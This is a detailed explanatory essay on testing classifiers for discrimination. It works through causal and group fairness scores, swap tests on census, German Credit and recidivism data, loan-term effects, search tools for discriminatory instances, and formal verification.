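Twelve of the twenty programs came from four published methods for building fair classifiers. One method penalizes a logistic regression for covariance with the protected attribute. Another builds a decision tree that accounts for the protected attribute when choosing splits. The other two, a naive Bayes classifier and a second kind of decision tree, rebalance the training data and flip some recorded outcomes. Galhotra and colleagues trained each method to be fair on sex in the census data, on race in the census data, and on sex in the credit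 data. The other eight programs were ordinary classifiers with no fairness feature. UMass Amherst's *Software Fairness* (2023), a set of lecture slides, lists them as naive Bayes, a decision tree, logistic regression and a support vector machine, each trained on both datasets.

These are some of the results for the census programs:

| Program | Trained to be fair on | Tested on | Group score | Causal score |
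|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with fair splits | sex | sex | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Decision tree with fair splits | sex | race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Decision tree with fair splits | race | race | 2.28% | 1.78% |
| Decision tree with fair splits | race | sex | 5.84% | 5.80% |
| Fair naive Bayes | race | race | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Fair naive Bayes | race | sex | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Ordinary naive Bayes | neither | sex | 0.26% | 0.32% |
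| Ordinary logistic regression | neither | race | 0.02% | 2.80% |

In the first row, the group score suggests that the training worked, but changing only the applicant's sex reversed more than one prediction in nine. Because sex has two values in these data, the two scores together imply that about 5.9% of applications did better as one sex and 5.4% as the other, so the changes almost cancelled out in the group score.

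The same tree's scores for race are nearly equal, so most of those changes went in the same direction. Neither score shows which race came out worse, because both are always positive.

Training for fairness on one attribute may also have increased discrimination on another. The naive Bayes classifier trained to be fair on race scored 34.50% on sex, while the ordinary version scored 0.32%. The evidence for the decision tree is weaker because Galhotra and colleagues didn't test the same tree with its fairness feature switched off. They also had to reimplement that method because the original code wasn't available, though they checked that their version reproduced the published results.

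The highest causal discrimination score in the study is 98.1%, for country of birth and race together. It came from the ordinary decision tree, which used no technique for removing discrimination, although the paper's abstract presents it as a failure of such techniques. The score is also poor evidence of racial discrimination, because the tree scored only 0.05% for race alone.

These two numbers imply that country alone should score about 96%. Suppose a tester fixes everything except country and race. With 41 countries and five races in the census data, that leaves a grid of 205 applications. If race matters for even one country, at least one in every 41 applications on that grid counts towards the race score. A race score of 0.05% therefore means that race matters in at most about 2% of grids. In the remaining grids where the output varies, about 96% of the total, it must vary with country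 alone. But the published list, which is meant to include single attributes scoring at least 5%, has no entry for country in this program. Either country belongs on the list or one of the scores is wrong, because the discrepancy is too large to be sampling error.

### Uniform inputs and real populations

Galhotra and colleagues prove that the group score can't exceed the causal score. When Themis draws every combination of values with equal probability, each group has the same mix of incomes, jobs and other attributes. The gap between two groups' approval rates then equals the net change in the approval rate when the same applications are switched from one group to the other, which can't exceed the causal score.

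Yet in 7 of the 32 reported pairs of scores for race and sex, the group score is larger than the causal score. For example, the fair logistic regression trained on race has a group score of 8.90% for sex and a causal score of 7.20%. The most likely explanation is sampling error, since both scores are estimates. Even for the same program, the decision tree with fair splits, the race score was 38.40% in one experiment and 36.6% in another.

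Sampling error also tends to raise the group score. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the highest rate minus the lowest is a biased estimate whenever the rates come from samples. Even if every group has the same true rate, the sampled rates will differ, and the group score measures the gap between the two most extreme. For example, if the true approval rate is 50% everywhere and Themis draws 664 applications per group, the measured gap will average about 2 percentage points between two groups and about 4.5 among five. The causal score is a single proportion and has no such bias. When nearly all changes go in one direction, the true scores are almost equal, so a small upward error is enough to lift the group score above the causal score.

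The theorem can fail with real applicants, because the groups no longer have the same mix of incomes and jobs. Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, trained neural networks on four datasets and reported both scores for ten combinations of network and protected attributes. The group score was higher in seven of them. For race in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the gap between groups was 15.1 points, but changing race altered only 2.8% of predictions. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

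They also found that reducing the group score can raise the causal score. One method, reweighing, gives some people more weight in training so that the groups' outcomes are better balanced. It narrowed the gap between groups in all ten combinations, but it raised the causal score in eight of them. Another method, reject option classification, made the causal score worse in all ten. This is almost inevitable, because the method gives people near the decision boundary the favourable outcome if they belong to the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one if they don't, so changing their group reverses the decision.

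Equal probabilities can also make the causal score misleading. Suppose a program uses race only for people born in the United States. Themis would draw each of the 41 countries equally often, so at most 2.4% of its applications could show a change. About nine in ten people in the Adult data were born in the United States, so the score on that data could be as high as 90%. The Themis score would be too high if a program discriminated only among combinations of attributes that rarely or never occur in real people. The low scores of the ordinary classifiers are therefore weak evidence that those programs would treat real applicants alike.

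*FairLay-ML* (2023) raises the same objection to uniform sampling, but also gives some evidence that the results aren't arbitrary. It compares models ranked most and least fair by a different measure, based on differences in error rates in labelled data. In 20 of 24 comparisons, Themis gave the less fair model the higher group score.

Galhotra and colleagues use the term "apparent discrimination" for either score when the tester calculates it on a chosen part of the input space, such as a bank's own customers. Themis can do this if the tester supplies suitable applications or describes how they are distributed, but the experiment with the twenty programs didn't evaluate that option. Apparent discrimination is usually more relevant to a lender deciding whether to use a model. A score calculated on uniformly sampled inputs is more useful for finding faults that current customers would rarely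 trigger.

### Which way the predictions change

*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) examines the direction of the changes, which the causal score ignores, and uses records of real people instead of random inputs. Joshi trained four kinds of model to predict whether people released from prison in Georgia would reoffend, then switched each person's recorded race between Black and white and compared the predictions. The paper gives the number of observations as 250,000, but its tables add up to 25,750, close to the 25,835 people reported in the American Statistical Association's *NIJ Recidivism Challenge Dataset*.

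Joshi's counts give these results, where a prediction is more lenient if the person is not expected to reoffend:

| Model | More lenient as Black | More lenient as white | Share changed | White lead in lenient predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 27 | 42 | 0.3% | 0.9 points |
| Linear discriminant | 619 | 0 | 2.4% | 4.9 points |
| Random forest | 320 | 361 | 2.6% | 6.3 points |
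| Gradient boosting | 585 | 132 | 2.8% | 4.7 points |

The last column compares the actual white and Black groups. Joshi's reported lead of 2.3 points for logistic regression doesn't match the counts, but the leads reported for the other three models are close. In all four models, the lead is larger than the share of predictions that changed, so the theorem fails here as well.

When race was swapped, all 619 changes in the linear discriminant model's predictions favoured the Black version of the person, yet the model still gave white people lenient predictions more often. Its other inputs put Black people at a disadvantage, and its use of race offset part of that. Treating everyone as white would have widened the gap from 4.9 to 7.3 points. Removing race from the model's calculation would produce a perfect swap test result but, on these figures, a less equal outcome.

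All its changes went one way because a linear model adds the same amount for a given race to everyone's score. Logistic regression is also linear, but Joshi trained 250 versions of each model on slightly different data, and a weight close to zero can easily change sign between versions. A random forest can combine race with other inputs, so race may help one person and hurt another.

To decide whether such changes could be chance, Joshi uses McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no results. If b predictions change in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is

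z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

The formula uses only the predictions that change. The test measures whether those changes favor one direction more than would be expected if each were equally likely to go either way. Joshi uses a variant called the mid-p test, which is suited to small counts. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the mid-p test with four alternatives and found that its false alarm rate stayed below the intended 5% in all 9,595 situations they tried.

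Joshi tested white and Black people separately. The linear discriminant and gradient boosting models had p-values close to zero for both groups. The random forest had p-values of 0.33 and 0.24, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. For Black people under logistic regression, 27 predictions were more lenient with race set to white and 14 were more lenient with race set to Black. Joshi reports a p-value of 0.0516 for this result, but by Fagerland and colleagues' formula it should be about 0.044, just below the cutoff.

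The random forest changed more predictions than the linear discriminant model (681 against 619), but McNemar's test was significant only for the linear discriminant model. The test is designed to detect whether changes go mostly in one direction, not how many there are. If a model changed 5,000 predictions in each direction, b − c would be zero and the result would not be significant. Ten changes, all in the same direction, would give a p-value of about 0.001, even among 25,750 people.

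One changed prediction is enough to show causal discrimination, so a non-significant result doesn't rule it out. The p-value instead helps assess whether the model would also favour one race on balance among similar people outside the sample. Joshi describes the linear discriminant and gradient boosting models as possibly showing "reverse discrimination" and not as discriminatory, but under Galhotra and colleagues' definition all four models discriminate, whichever group benefits.

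Reporting the number of changes in each direction, or keeping each person's result, avoids much of this confusion. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes such an audit for software that scores job applicants. The audit takes a candidate's actual score and subtracts the score they would get if the protected inputs were set to those of the privileged group. A negative difference means the protected inputs lowered the candidate's score. The audit flags the case only if the difference moves the candidate across the hiring threshold, so it can flag a small effect for someone near the threshold but not a larger one for someone far below it.

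## A German credit model with the applicant's sex reversed

Verma and Rubin ran a swap test on the German Credit data, the 1,000 loan records also used for eight of Galhotra and colleagues' twenty programs. They started from real applicants instead of randomly generated ones, and they checked the same model against fifteen other definitions of fairness. Reversing the applicant's sex changed the model's decision for 8.8% of applicants. After they retrained the model without the sex-related inputs, the reversal changed no decisions. A model that never receives the attribute passes a swap test whatever else it uses, so this result doesn't show, as they inferred, that no other input was acting as a proxy for sex.

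### The 8.8% and the approval rates

The model is a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a chance of good credit. Verma and Rubin trained it on 90% of the records and tested it on the other 10%, ten times, with a different tenth each time. "Approved" means the model predicted good credit. One field in the data combines sex with marital status and seemed to contain no single women, so Verma and Rubin compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women.

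For each applicant in the test set, they made a copy of the opposite sex with the same loan, savings, job, age and other attributes. One applicant, whom they call Alice, is a married 22-year-old who wants to borrow 1,567 Deutschmarks over 12 months to buy a television. The model gives her an 88% chance of good credit.

The approval rates for the real men and women look like this:

| Applicants compared | Men approved | Women approved |
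|---|---|---|
| All | 81% | 75% |
| Matched on amount, credit history, employment and age | 46% | 49% |
| Those who turned out to be good borrowers | 86% | 86% |
| Those who turned out to be bad borrowers | 70% | 55% |

Most of the six-point gap in the first row comes from the bad borrowers. They are about a third of the applicants, so a 15-point gap among them contributes about five points overall. The model approves good borrowers of both sexes at about the same rate, but among applicants who go on to default, it approves men more often than women.

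Verma and Rubin count the six-point gap as a failure and the three-point gap after matching as too small to matter, but they don't test either for statistical significance. The matched rates are also far below the overall rates, which suggests that they describe one profile of weaker applicants rather than the whole pool. The matched rates are therefore weak evidence that credit factors explain the six-point gap.

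As a causal discrimination score, the 8.8% includes changes in both directions, and Verma and Rubin don't report how many went each way. The model's weights suggest that the direction depends on marital status. The combined field adds 0.16 to a single man's score and subtracts 0.04 from a married man's, 0.08 from a married or divorced woman's and 0.14 from a divorced man's. Changing Alice into a married man would raise her 88% by a little under half a percentage point, and changing her into a divorced man would lower it by a little over half a point. Married and divorced women share one category, but married and divorced men have separate ones, so the tester has to choose which male category to assign to a woman.

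These weights also make 8.8% surprisingly high. The score is in log-odds, and these swaps shift it by at most 0.06, which changes an applicant's chance by at most 1.5 percentage points. For 8.8% of decisions to change, 8.8% of applicants would have to be within 1.5 points of the cutoff. Swapping single men with women would shift the score by 0.24, or up to 6 points, which would fit better, but Verma and Rubin say they left single men out. Either the weights or the 8.8% probably comes from a slightly different set-up from the one they describe.

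### Why a model without the attribute always passes

Verma and Rubin's test can't detect whether a model retrained without sex relies on proxies for it. The test reverses the applicant's sex and copies every other input, proxies included, so the retrained model computes the same f(x) for the original and the copy. No decision changes, whatever f is. This contradicts their reasoning that the retrained model would also have changed some decisions if another input had been a proxy for sex.

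Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least five years in their current job, and 100 men and 100 women apply:

| Years in the job | Men | Women | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 60 | refused |
| 8 | 70 | 40 | approved |

The men average 6.2 years in their jobs and the women 4.4. A woman with two years in her job is refused, and she is still refused when her sex is changed to male. Reversing sex doesn't change the decision for any of the other 199 applicants either. The causal discrimination score is zero, yet the lender approves 70% of the men and 40% of the women. Even if the form had a separate field for "Mr" or "Ms" and the lender approved only people who ticked "Mr", a tester who changed only the sex field would find no changes in the decisions.

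Later in the same paper, Verma and Rubin treat years in a job as a proxy for sex in a causal graph that they drew to illustrate other definitions. They assumed that link instead of estimating it, so the graph doesn't prove that the model used a proxy, but it is hard to reconcile with their reading of the zero.

In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) discuss a hiring model whose only inputs are hair length and work experience, both of which differ between men and women in their data. The applicant's sex can't be flipped because it isn't an input. They instead compare each woman with a similar man whose hair length and experience may differ from hers, so the proxies change along with sex.

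The retrained model's approval rates could help show whether other inputs stand in for sex, but Verma and Rubin don't report them. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022) ran that check on the same data in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*. They trained six kinds of model with and without sex as an input and tested whether approval depended on sex by more than chance would explain. The models trained with sex failed most of the tests. Most of the models trained without it passed, but a neural network still failed statistical parity, with a p-value of about 0.01. A decision tree that had passed also failed once they changed the range of settings tried in training, a choice that any lender might make. All the models trained without sex would score zero on a swap test, including the ones that failed here.

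A proxy can be hard to spot, as it was in the failing tree. Hurlin and colleagues looked for single inputs that would make the tree pass if set to the same value for everyone. One was whether the applicant had a telephone, which has little to do with sex or default in these data. Treating everyone as having no telephone raised the p-value from 0.02 to 0.52 and barely reduced the tree's accuracy. Their explanation is that inputs can reveal sex in combination even when none does so alone. Deleting an input and retraining was less reliable, and the tree still failed after they removed credit history, savings or loan purpose.

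The logistic regression may well have been free of strong proxies, as Verma and Rubin believed. The failures that Hurlin and colleagues highlight came from models that can combine inputs in more complicated ways. But passing their test is also weak evidence. With 690 people recorded as men and 310 as women, and approval rates around 80%, a gap in approval rates has to exceed about five percentage points to be statistically significant. They also tested the models on the same records they used to train them.

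Lenders generally can't use sex as an input, so the retrained model is closer to what a bank would run. A perfect swap test result for such a model confirms only that sex is missing from the inputs.

### Measuring the distance between ages

Verma and Rubin also tested individual fairness with a similarity metric based on age. They set the distance between two applicants at their age difference divided by 56, the largest difference in the data. The model met the condition if the two applicants' predicted chances of good credit differed by no more than that distance. For each applicant in the test set, they generated copies that differed only in age, by 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 years.

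| Age difference | Violations | Average difference found | Difference allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.0% | 2 points | 9 points |
| 10 years | 0.5% | 5 points | 18 points |
| 15 years | 1.8% | 10 points | 27 points |
| 20 years | 4.5% | 20 points | 36 points |
| 25 years | 6.7% | 30 points | 45 points |

They conclude that the metric matters a great deal and should be chosen carefully. The table supports this more strongly than their discussion suggests. With a five-year age difference, the applicants' chances differed by two percentage points on average, so the model did not ignore age. The first row shows zero because the metric allowed a difference of up to nine points.

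Someone who thinks age should have no bearing on credit would put two applicants who differ only in age at distance 0, so any difference in their chances would be a violation. If a logistic regression gives age any weight, changing an applicant's age always changes their chance at least slightly. With the same model and applicants, the violation rate for a five-year age gap would therefore be 100% instead of 0%. Halving all the distances would allow a difference of about 22 points for a 25-year gap, which is below the average difference of 30 points.

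Dividing age differences by 56, the gap in years between the oldest and youngest people in the file, allows two applicants 25 years apart to have chances that differ by 45 percentage points. Nothing about credit risk justifies using 56. Adding one very old borrower would shrink every distance and tighten the condition for everybody.

### What the sex field records

A more basic problem with the results for men and women is that the data don't reliably record each applicant's sex. Grömping checked the records against older German sources and found serious errors in the list that explains the codes. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the corrected version based on her work, single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from that code.

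The old list gave the shared code to women only. The 310 "women" therefore include an unknown number of single men, and Alice may have been one of them. The people labelled as single men must belong to another category, since single men share the women's code. The wrong labels are probably also why the data appear to include no single women, which led Verma and Rubin to restrict their comparison.

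The 8.8% can still describe how often changing a code changed the model's decision, but it no longer measures discrimination by sex. The approval rates of 81% and 75%, and the rates after matching, compare two groups whose make-up is partly unknown. Hurlin and colleagues used the same field, so their failing models show that omitting a field need not remove its influence, but not that the models treated women worse. The age experiment is more reliable because it uses a different field, and the argument about f(x) doesn't depend on data.

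Other features of the data limit what it can say about lending:

- The bank granted all 1,000 loans, between 1973 and 1975, so the file contains nobody whom it refused.
- Bad loans are heavily overrepresented, which means that approval rates on these records don't match those of any real pool of applicants.
- The loan amounts are not the original figures. Someone transformed them in a way that preserves their order, and the formula is unknown.

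In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Fabris, Messina and colleagues surveyed 558 articles on fairness and found that 35 used German Credit, making it the third most popular dataset. Many researchers kept treating sex as a usable field after the correction appeared, in experiments that Fabris and colleagues call "noisy at best". *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) splits the combined field into sex and marital status as if this were possible, and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still sorts the applicants into men and women using the old categories.

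### Loan terms as part of the decision

Alice's male copy asks for the same 1,567 marks over the same 12 months, but a bank often decides how much to lend and for how long, as well as whether to lend. Suppose a bank offers men 3,000 marks and equally qualified women 2,000, and its model approves both loans. A swap test that changes a woman's sex but keeps her loan at 2,000 marks would show no difference in the decision, even though the bank would have offered her 1,000 marks more as a man.

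Earlier work on these data mostly treated the loan terms as harmless. Verma and Rubin assume in their causal graph that any effect of sex on the loan amount is non-discriminatory. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) corrects for the influence of sex on savings, housing and checking accounts, but not on the loan amount or duration.

Kanubala, Valera and Gupta (2024), in *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions*, instead separate the applicant's characteristics from the terms of the loan. They use a causal model to estimate what terms each person would have received as the other sex and how those terms would affect repayment. In the German data, treating women as men increased the loan amount by about 20% and the duration by about 10%, and reduced the odds of repayment by 9%.

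Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, repeated the analysis with a more flexible model. They calculated a total effect, which lets the applicant's other characteristics change with sex, and a direct effect, which holds them fixed and is therefore a swap test applied to the loan terms. If women had been treated as men, the median increase in their loans would have been 253 marks by the total effect and 165 marks by the direct effect. The total effect on loan duration was 1.29 months.

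The loan terms also affect the records a model learns from. Majumdar and colleagues estimate that 8% of the men who defaulted would have repaid on the terms given to women, while only 1% of the men who repaid would have defaulted on those terms. If that is right, the larger loans made men look riskier than they were, and a model trained on the records would overestimate men's risk too. Deleting the loan terms from the inputs wouldn't fix this, because the terms have already affected who repaid.

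Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the bank's seemingly generous terms disadvantaged men. They calculate that giving men the women's terms would cut both the bank's expected losses on men and the interest men pay by about a fifth. But someone who borrows less pays less interest, and a man who needed the full amount might not feel better off.

Both analyses rely on the faulty sex field, so the German figures illustrate the method better than they measure the bank's conduct. Majumdar and colleagues also studied 2017 mortgage records from New York, which don't have this coding error. If women there had been treated as men, they would have received a median of about $29,500 more in total, but only about $6,700 more through the direct effect of sex. A swap test on the mortgage amount would detect only the direct effect, because the rest comes through income and other characteristics that the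 test holds fixed.

All these estimates assume that the lender sets the terms. Verma and Rubin describe the same German field as the amount the applicant requested, and if women asked for smaller loans, some of the gap reflects their requests. Separating the effect of those requests from the lender's decisions would take both the requested and the offered amount, but the German data have only one figure for each loan.

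## Searching neural networks for applicants treated differently

A swap test on past applicants can find only the discrimination that those applicants trigger. Themis uses random applicants, which cover a wider range but reveal few cases when discrimination is rare. For one of the census programs, changing sex altered 0.32% of predictions, so a random tester would need about 310 applications to find one case. Since 2018, software engineers have built tools that search for such cases instead, mostly in neural networks trained on census, credit and bank marketing records. These tools find thousands of cases, but the totals depend heavily on how each tool searches, and many of the applicants they generate could not exist.

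### What the tools look for

An individual discriminatory instance is an input for which the model's output changes when only the protected attribute changes. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) gives the example of a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 from age, relationship, type of employer and occupation. If the network predicts "no" for a 23-year-old but "yes" when only the age changes to 33, the 23-year-old's record is a discriminatory instance.

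People of 33 tend to earn more than people of 23, so a network that predicts income well will have many discriminatory instances for age. Whether these are unfair depends on how someone uses the prediction. The tools have no similarity metric that could allow for this, and they count every instance as a fault.

One discriminatory instance is enough to prove causal discrimination, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, try to find as many as possible so they can retrain the network on them. This is why this research measures success by the number of instances found.

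### From random search to gradients

Aequitas, a tool from 2018, works in two phases. It first runs random inputs until it has a set of discriminatory instances, then makes small changes to each one's unprotected attributes and checks whether the result is another such instance. The second phase works because networks usually give similar inputs similar outputs. If a 23-year-old and a 33-year-old get different predictions, they will probably still get different predictions if both work one more hour a week. The most directed version of Aequitas favours changes to the attributes most likely to produce another instance, but it uses the same probabilities for every applicant.

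Zhang and colleagues' tool, ADF, replaces much of the guesswork with gradients, which measure how quickly a network's output changes as each input changes. The tester needs access to the network's internal numbers to calculate them. ADF takes these steps:

1. It starts from a real record and tries every other value of the protected attribute. If the prediction changes, it has found an instance.
2. If not, it keeps the altered copy whose output differs most from the original's.
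3. It calculates the gradients for both versions. Wherever the two gradients for an unprotected attribute have the same sign, it moves that attribute one step in that direction in both versions.
4. It repeats this until the two versions get different predictions or it runs out of attempts.
5. Around each instance it then looks for more, this time changing the attributes that affect the output least, one step up or down at random.

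Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the census record of a man who works 40 hours a week and whose native country is missing. Changing his sex does not change the prediction. ADF then raises his hours to 41, moves three other fields by one step each, and replaces the missing country with the last country on the list, because the code for "missing" is outside the range it allows. Changing the sex of this new person does change the prediction. The second phase sets the hours back to 40 and records another instance.

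On tabular data, ADF generated about 25 times as many instances as Aequitas on average.

### Searching from outside the network

A tester who can see only a model's predicted probabilities can't use ADF. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced ExpGA for this situation. ExpGA first ranks the inputs for each record using LIME, which estimates how much each input contributed to one prediction. Records in which the protected attribute ranks high become the starting population, with the cutoff set so that about a fifth of records qualify.

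A genetic algorithm then creates new applicants from these. Each applicant's fitness is the difference between the model's predicted probabilities for two versions of that applicant, such as male and female. Fitter applicants are more likely to survive into the next round, where pairs exchange blocks of fields and some fields change at random. After each round, ExpGA checks every applicant with a swap test. When testing for sex discrimination in the census data, ExpGA took 0.03 seconds per instance, compared with 0.14 for ADF and 2 for Aequitas.

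Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, search the inputs to a generative model instead of the fields of a record. They train a generative adversarial network to turn lists of random numbers into records that resemble the training data. Training takes about 13 minutes on average. They generate a million records, run the model under test on them, and keep the ones it classifies confidently. They then train a linear classifier to separate the random lists that lead to one prediction from those that lead to the other.

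This gives a flat boundary w·z + b = 0 among the lists z, where w has length 1. The tool moves each list straight to the boundary,

z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w,

and also tries a point 0.3 to either side, since the flat boundary only approximates the real one. It turns the three points back into records and runs a swap test on them until it finds an instance. Because the move takes a single calculation, there is no step-by-step search.

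Fan and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both ran their rivals' tools on neural networks, with a limit of one hour. The instances found were:

| Tool | Census, sex (2022) | Census, sex (2023) | Census, race (2022) | Census, race (2023) | Bank, age (2022) | Bank, age (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 1,797 | 3,484 | 551 | 3,393 | 2,915 | 1,435 |
| ADF | 24,974 | 11,540 | 8,097 | 11,827 | 11,852 | 3,979 |
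| ExpGA | 141,049 | 40,877 | 30,171 | 4,215 | 27,099 | 24,691 |
| Latent Imitator | – | 86,065 | – | 132,018 | – | 145,901 |

These results are now out of date as a comparison of tools, and the comparison was never very stable. ExpGA found nearly four times as many instances for race as ADF in the 2022 experiment, but about a third as many in 2023. The networks and settings differed, and some runs in 2023 ended early. At its reported speed, ExpGA would have taken about 17 minutes to find its 40,877 instances for sex.

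### Adding a causal graph

CausalFT, published by Du and Chen in October 2025, is the most recent of the five methods. It guides existing search tools, including ADF and ExpGA. It uses the training data to estimate a causal graph and picks the unprotected attribute most strongly affected by the protected one. In the census data, this is marital status for age and relationship for sex. CausalFT then treats both attributes as protected during the search, so the two versions of an applicant may differ in both, and the search changes only the other fields.

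Some of the resulting pairs differ in more than the protected attribute, so they don't meet the definition. CausalFT tries to repair them by finding a real record that differs from one member of the pair in the protected attribute alone. In one census example, the search paired a separated man with a married woman who got a different prediction. CausalFT then found a real record of a married man who matched the woman in every field except sex, and the network still made different predictions for the two.

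Du and Chen tested six search tools on eight datasets and four models, letting each tool generate 10,000 inputs. Adding CausalFT improved the result in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons, or 93%. In one of the larger gains, the tool NeuronFair found 3,440 instances instead of 3,020 for sex in a Dutch census dataset. CausalFT added at most about 270 seconds of running time. Choosing the second attribute by correlation instead of causation did worse in 64% of comparisons and about equally well in most of the others.

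Calling the method "causal" overstates what it does. In the graph for the census data, age affects sex through marital status, which can't be true of people. This matters little when the graph only guides the search, since an instance still counts only if the network gives different predictions. But the graph can't be used to decide what would have been different had someone been born another sex. Du and Chen also didn't include Latent Imitator among their six tools, so their results don't show which of the two newest approaches finds more.

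### Applicants who could not exist

The relationship field in the census data has "husband" as one of its values. Changing only a husband's sex produces a female husband, a combination unlikely to appear in the training data. If the network's prediction changes, this proves that sex affects its output for at least some inputs, but it is poor evidence of how the network treats real women.

Searching creates more unrealistic applicants. ADF keeps each field within its permitted range but doesn't check whether the fields make sense together. ExpGA swaps fields between people, so it can combine one person's occupation with another's schooling. Xiao and colleagues give loans to 10-year-olds as an example of what existing tools can generate, and argue that such cases lead to false estimates of a model's fairness.

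Latent Imitator searches among records that look natural. To check this, the researchers scored each tool's records from 0 to 100% by how closely each field's values, and the relationships between pairs of fields, matched the original data. When sex was the protected attribute in the census data, Latent Imitator scored 81%, ADF 64%, Aequitas 51% and ExpGA 41%. Latent Imitator also had the highest score in every other setting.

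That is an improvement, but the score describes a whole set of records, so a set can score well and still contain some impossible people. The score also applies to the generated applicants before the tester swaps the protected attribute. However realistic a generated husband is, changing his sex produces a female husband.

Du and Chen go further and require one member of each pair to be a real record from the test data. This seems to make the search unnecessary. The other member is just the real record with the protected attribute changed, so an ordinary swap test on all the real records would find the same pairs.

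Their counts don't fit this rule either. They have 300 test records from the German credit data, which can form at most 300 pairs that differ only in a two-valued sex field. Yet they report an average of about 2,440 such pairs for the search tools without CausalFT. Either they applied the rule less strictly than they describe or the counts include something else.

### What the number found measures

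ADF's census example includes two instances that differ by one hour of work a week. A tool that searches around each instance it finds can collect thousands of such near-duplicates, all from the same small fault in the network. A tool that searches more widely might find fewer instances but more separate faults.

The number of discriminatory instances found also depends on a tool's settings. When Xiao and colleagues tried only the point on the estimated boundary, they found 50,820 instances in the bank network. When they also tried the points 0.3 to either side, they found 145,901, although the network and the discrimination in it had not changed.

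Random sampling would also have done better than its reputation. Xiao and colleagues measured how often random inputs to their networks were instances, before any retraining. Multiplying those rates by a million gives the number a tester could expect from a million random inputs:

| Network and attribute | Share of random inputs | Expected in a million | Found by ADF | Found by Latent Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
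| Census, race | 7.1% | 71,000 | 11,827 | 132,018 |
| Census, age | 10.7% | 107,000 | 12,078 | 148,221 |
| Credit, age | 42.0% | 420,000 | 6,090 | 261,504 |
| Bank, age | 25.8% | 258,000 | 3,979 | 145,901 |

A million random inputs would find more discriminatory instances than ADF in all four rows and more than Latent Imitator in two of them. The comparison isn't exact, because the tools had an hour and a tester might not be able to run that many inputs in that time. But discriminatory instances were not rare in these networks. A guided search is more useful when they are rare, or when the tester wants natural cases.

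The causal discrimination score, the share of inputs that are instances, is a better measure of a model than the number of instances found, provided the tester states which inputs it covers. Among the real census records, 26.9% were instances for age, two and a half times the share among random inputs to the same network. The score also depends on how many values of the protected attribute are tried. Zhang and Sun trained a network on the same bank marketing data as Xiao and colleagues and found that 1.4% of inputs were instances for age, while Xiao and colleagues found 27.9% among real records. Much of this difference is probably because Zhang and Sun divided people into two age groups, although the networks also differed.

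Du and Chen's results have a similar problem. Two of their three measures are gaps between groups among the generated inputs, and they count a wider gap as better testing. Adding CausalFT to a search tool called SG widened one network's gap between men and women from 7.5 to 12.3 points. The gap widened because CausalFT led SG to choose different people, not because the network had become less fair.

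### Proving that no pair exists

A search that finds no discrimination doesn't prove that there is none. Proving that requires testing every possible input, which is practical for some datasets. By Du and Chen's count, the law school data allow only 9.2 million inputs. A computer testing a million inputs a second could try them all in about nine seconds and obtain the exact causal discrimination score. The census data allow 4.8 billion, which would take 80 minutes. Their largest dataset, KDD, allows about 4 × 10¹⁵, which would take 131 years.

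Formal verification is meant to cover large input spaces without running each input. Du and Chen mention FairQuant, a tool intended to certify the individual fairness of neural networks through symbolic interval analysis. Interval analysis calculates the lowest and highest outputs that the network could produce for any input in a given region.

Suppose a tiny network predicts a high income when its score is above zero, and the score is

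max(0, e − 10) + 0.5a − 2.2,

where e is years of education, from 0 to 16, and a is 0 for one sex and 1 for the other. A verifier can divide the inputs like this:

| Years of education | Score if a = 0 | Score if a = 1 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | −2.2 to 3.8 | −1.7 to 4.3 | undecided, so split |
| 0 to 11 | −2.2 to −1.2 | −1.7 to −0.7 | no discriminating pair |
| 12 | −0.2 | 0.3 | discriminating pair |
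| 13 to 16 | 0.8 to 3.8 | 1.3 to 4.3 | no discriminating pair |

For e from 0 to 11 years, every score is below zero for both sexes, so changing an applicant's sex cannot change the prediction. Two calculations are enough to show this for all twelve whole-number values of e, and would also show it for the fractions of a year in between.

In a real network the bounds are looser than this. If one neuron's output is e and another's is −e, their sum is always zero, but adding their intervals gives −16 to 16. Symbolic interval analysis reduces this looseness by carrying the formulas forward so that such terms can cancel. The max(0, ·) steps still introduce some, and it builds up from layer to layer.

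A verifier can try to resolve undecided regions by splitting them into smaller ones, but the number of regions grows quickly. Splitting the range of each of 12 inputs in half gives 4,096 regions, and splitting each half again gives nearly 17 million. A verifier with a time limit may therefore prove some regions free of discriminating pairs, find pairs in others, and leave the rest undecided. The undecided regions may contain pairs, so a tester can't count them as passes.

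Impossible applicants are a problem here too, because a proof that covers all inputs fails if the prediction changes for even one of them, such as a female husband. A tester can exclude such combinations in advance, but the value of the proof then depends on the quality of the list of exclusions.

### Retraining on the cases found

The usual repair is to give both members of a discriminating pair the same label, add them to the training data and retrain the network. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced discrimination in their tabular networks by 57.2% on average.

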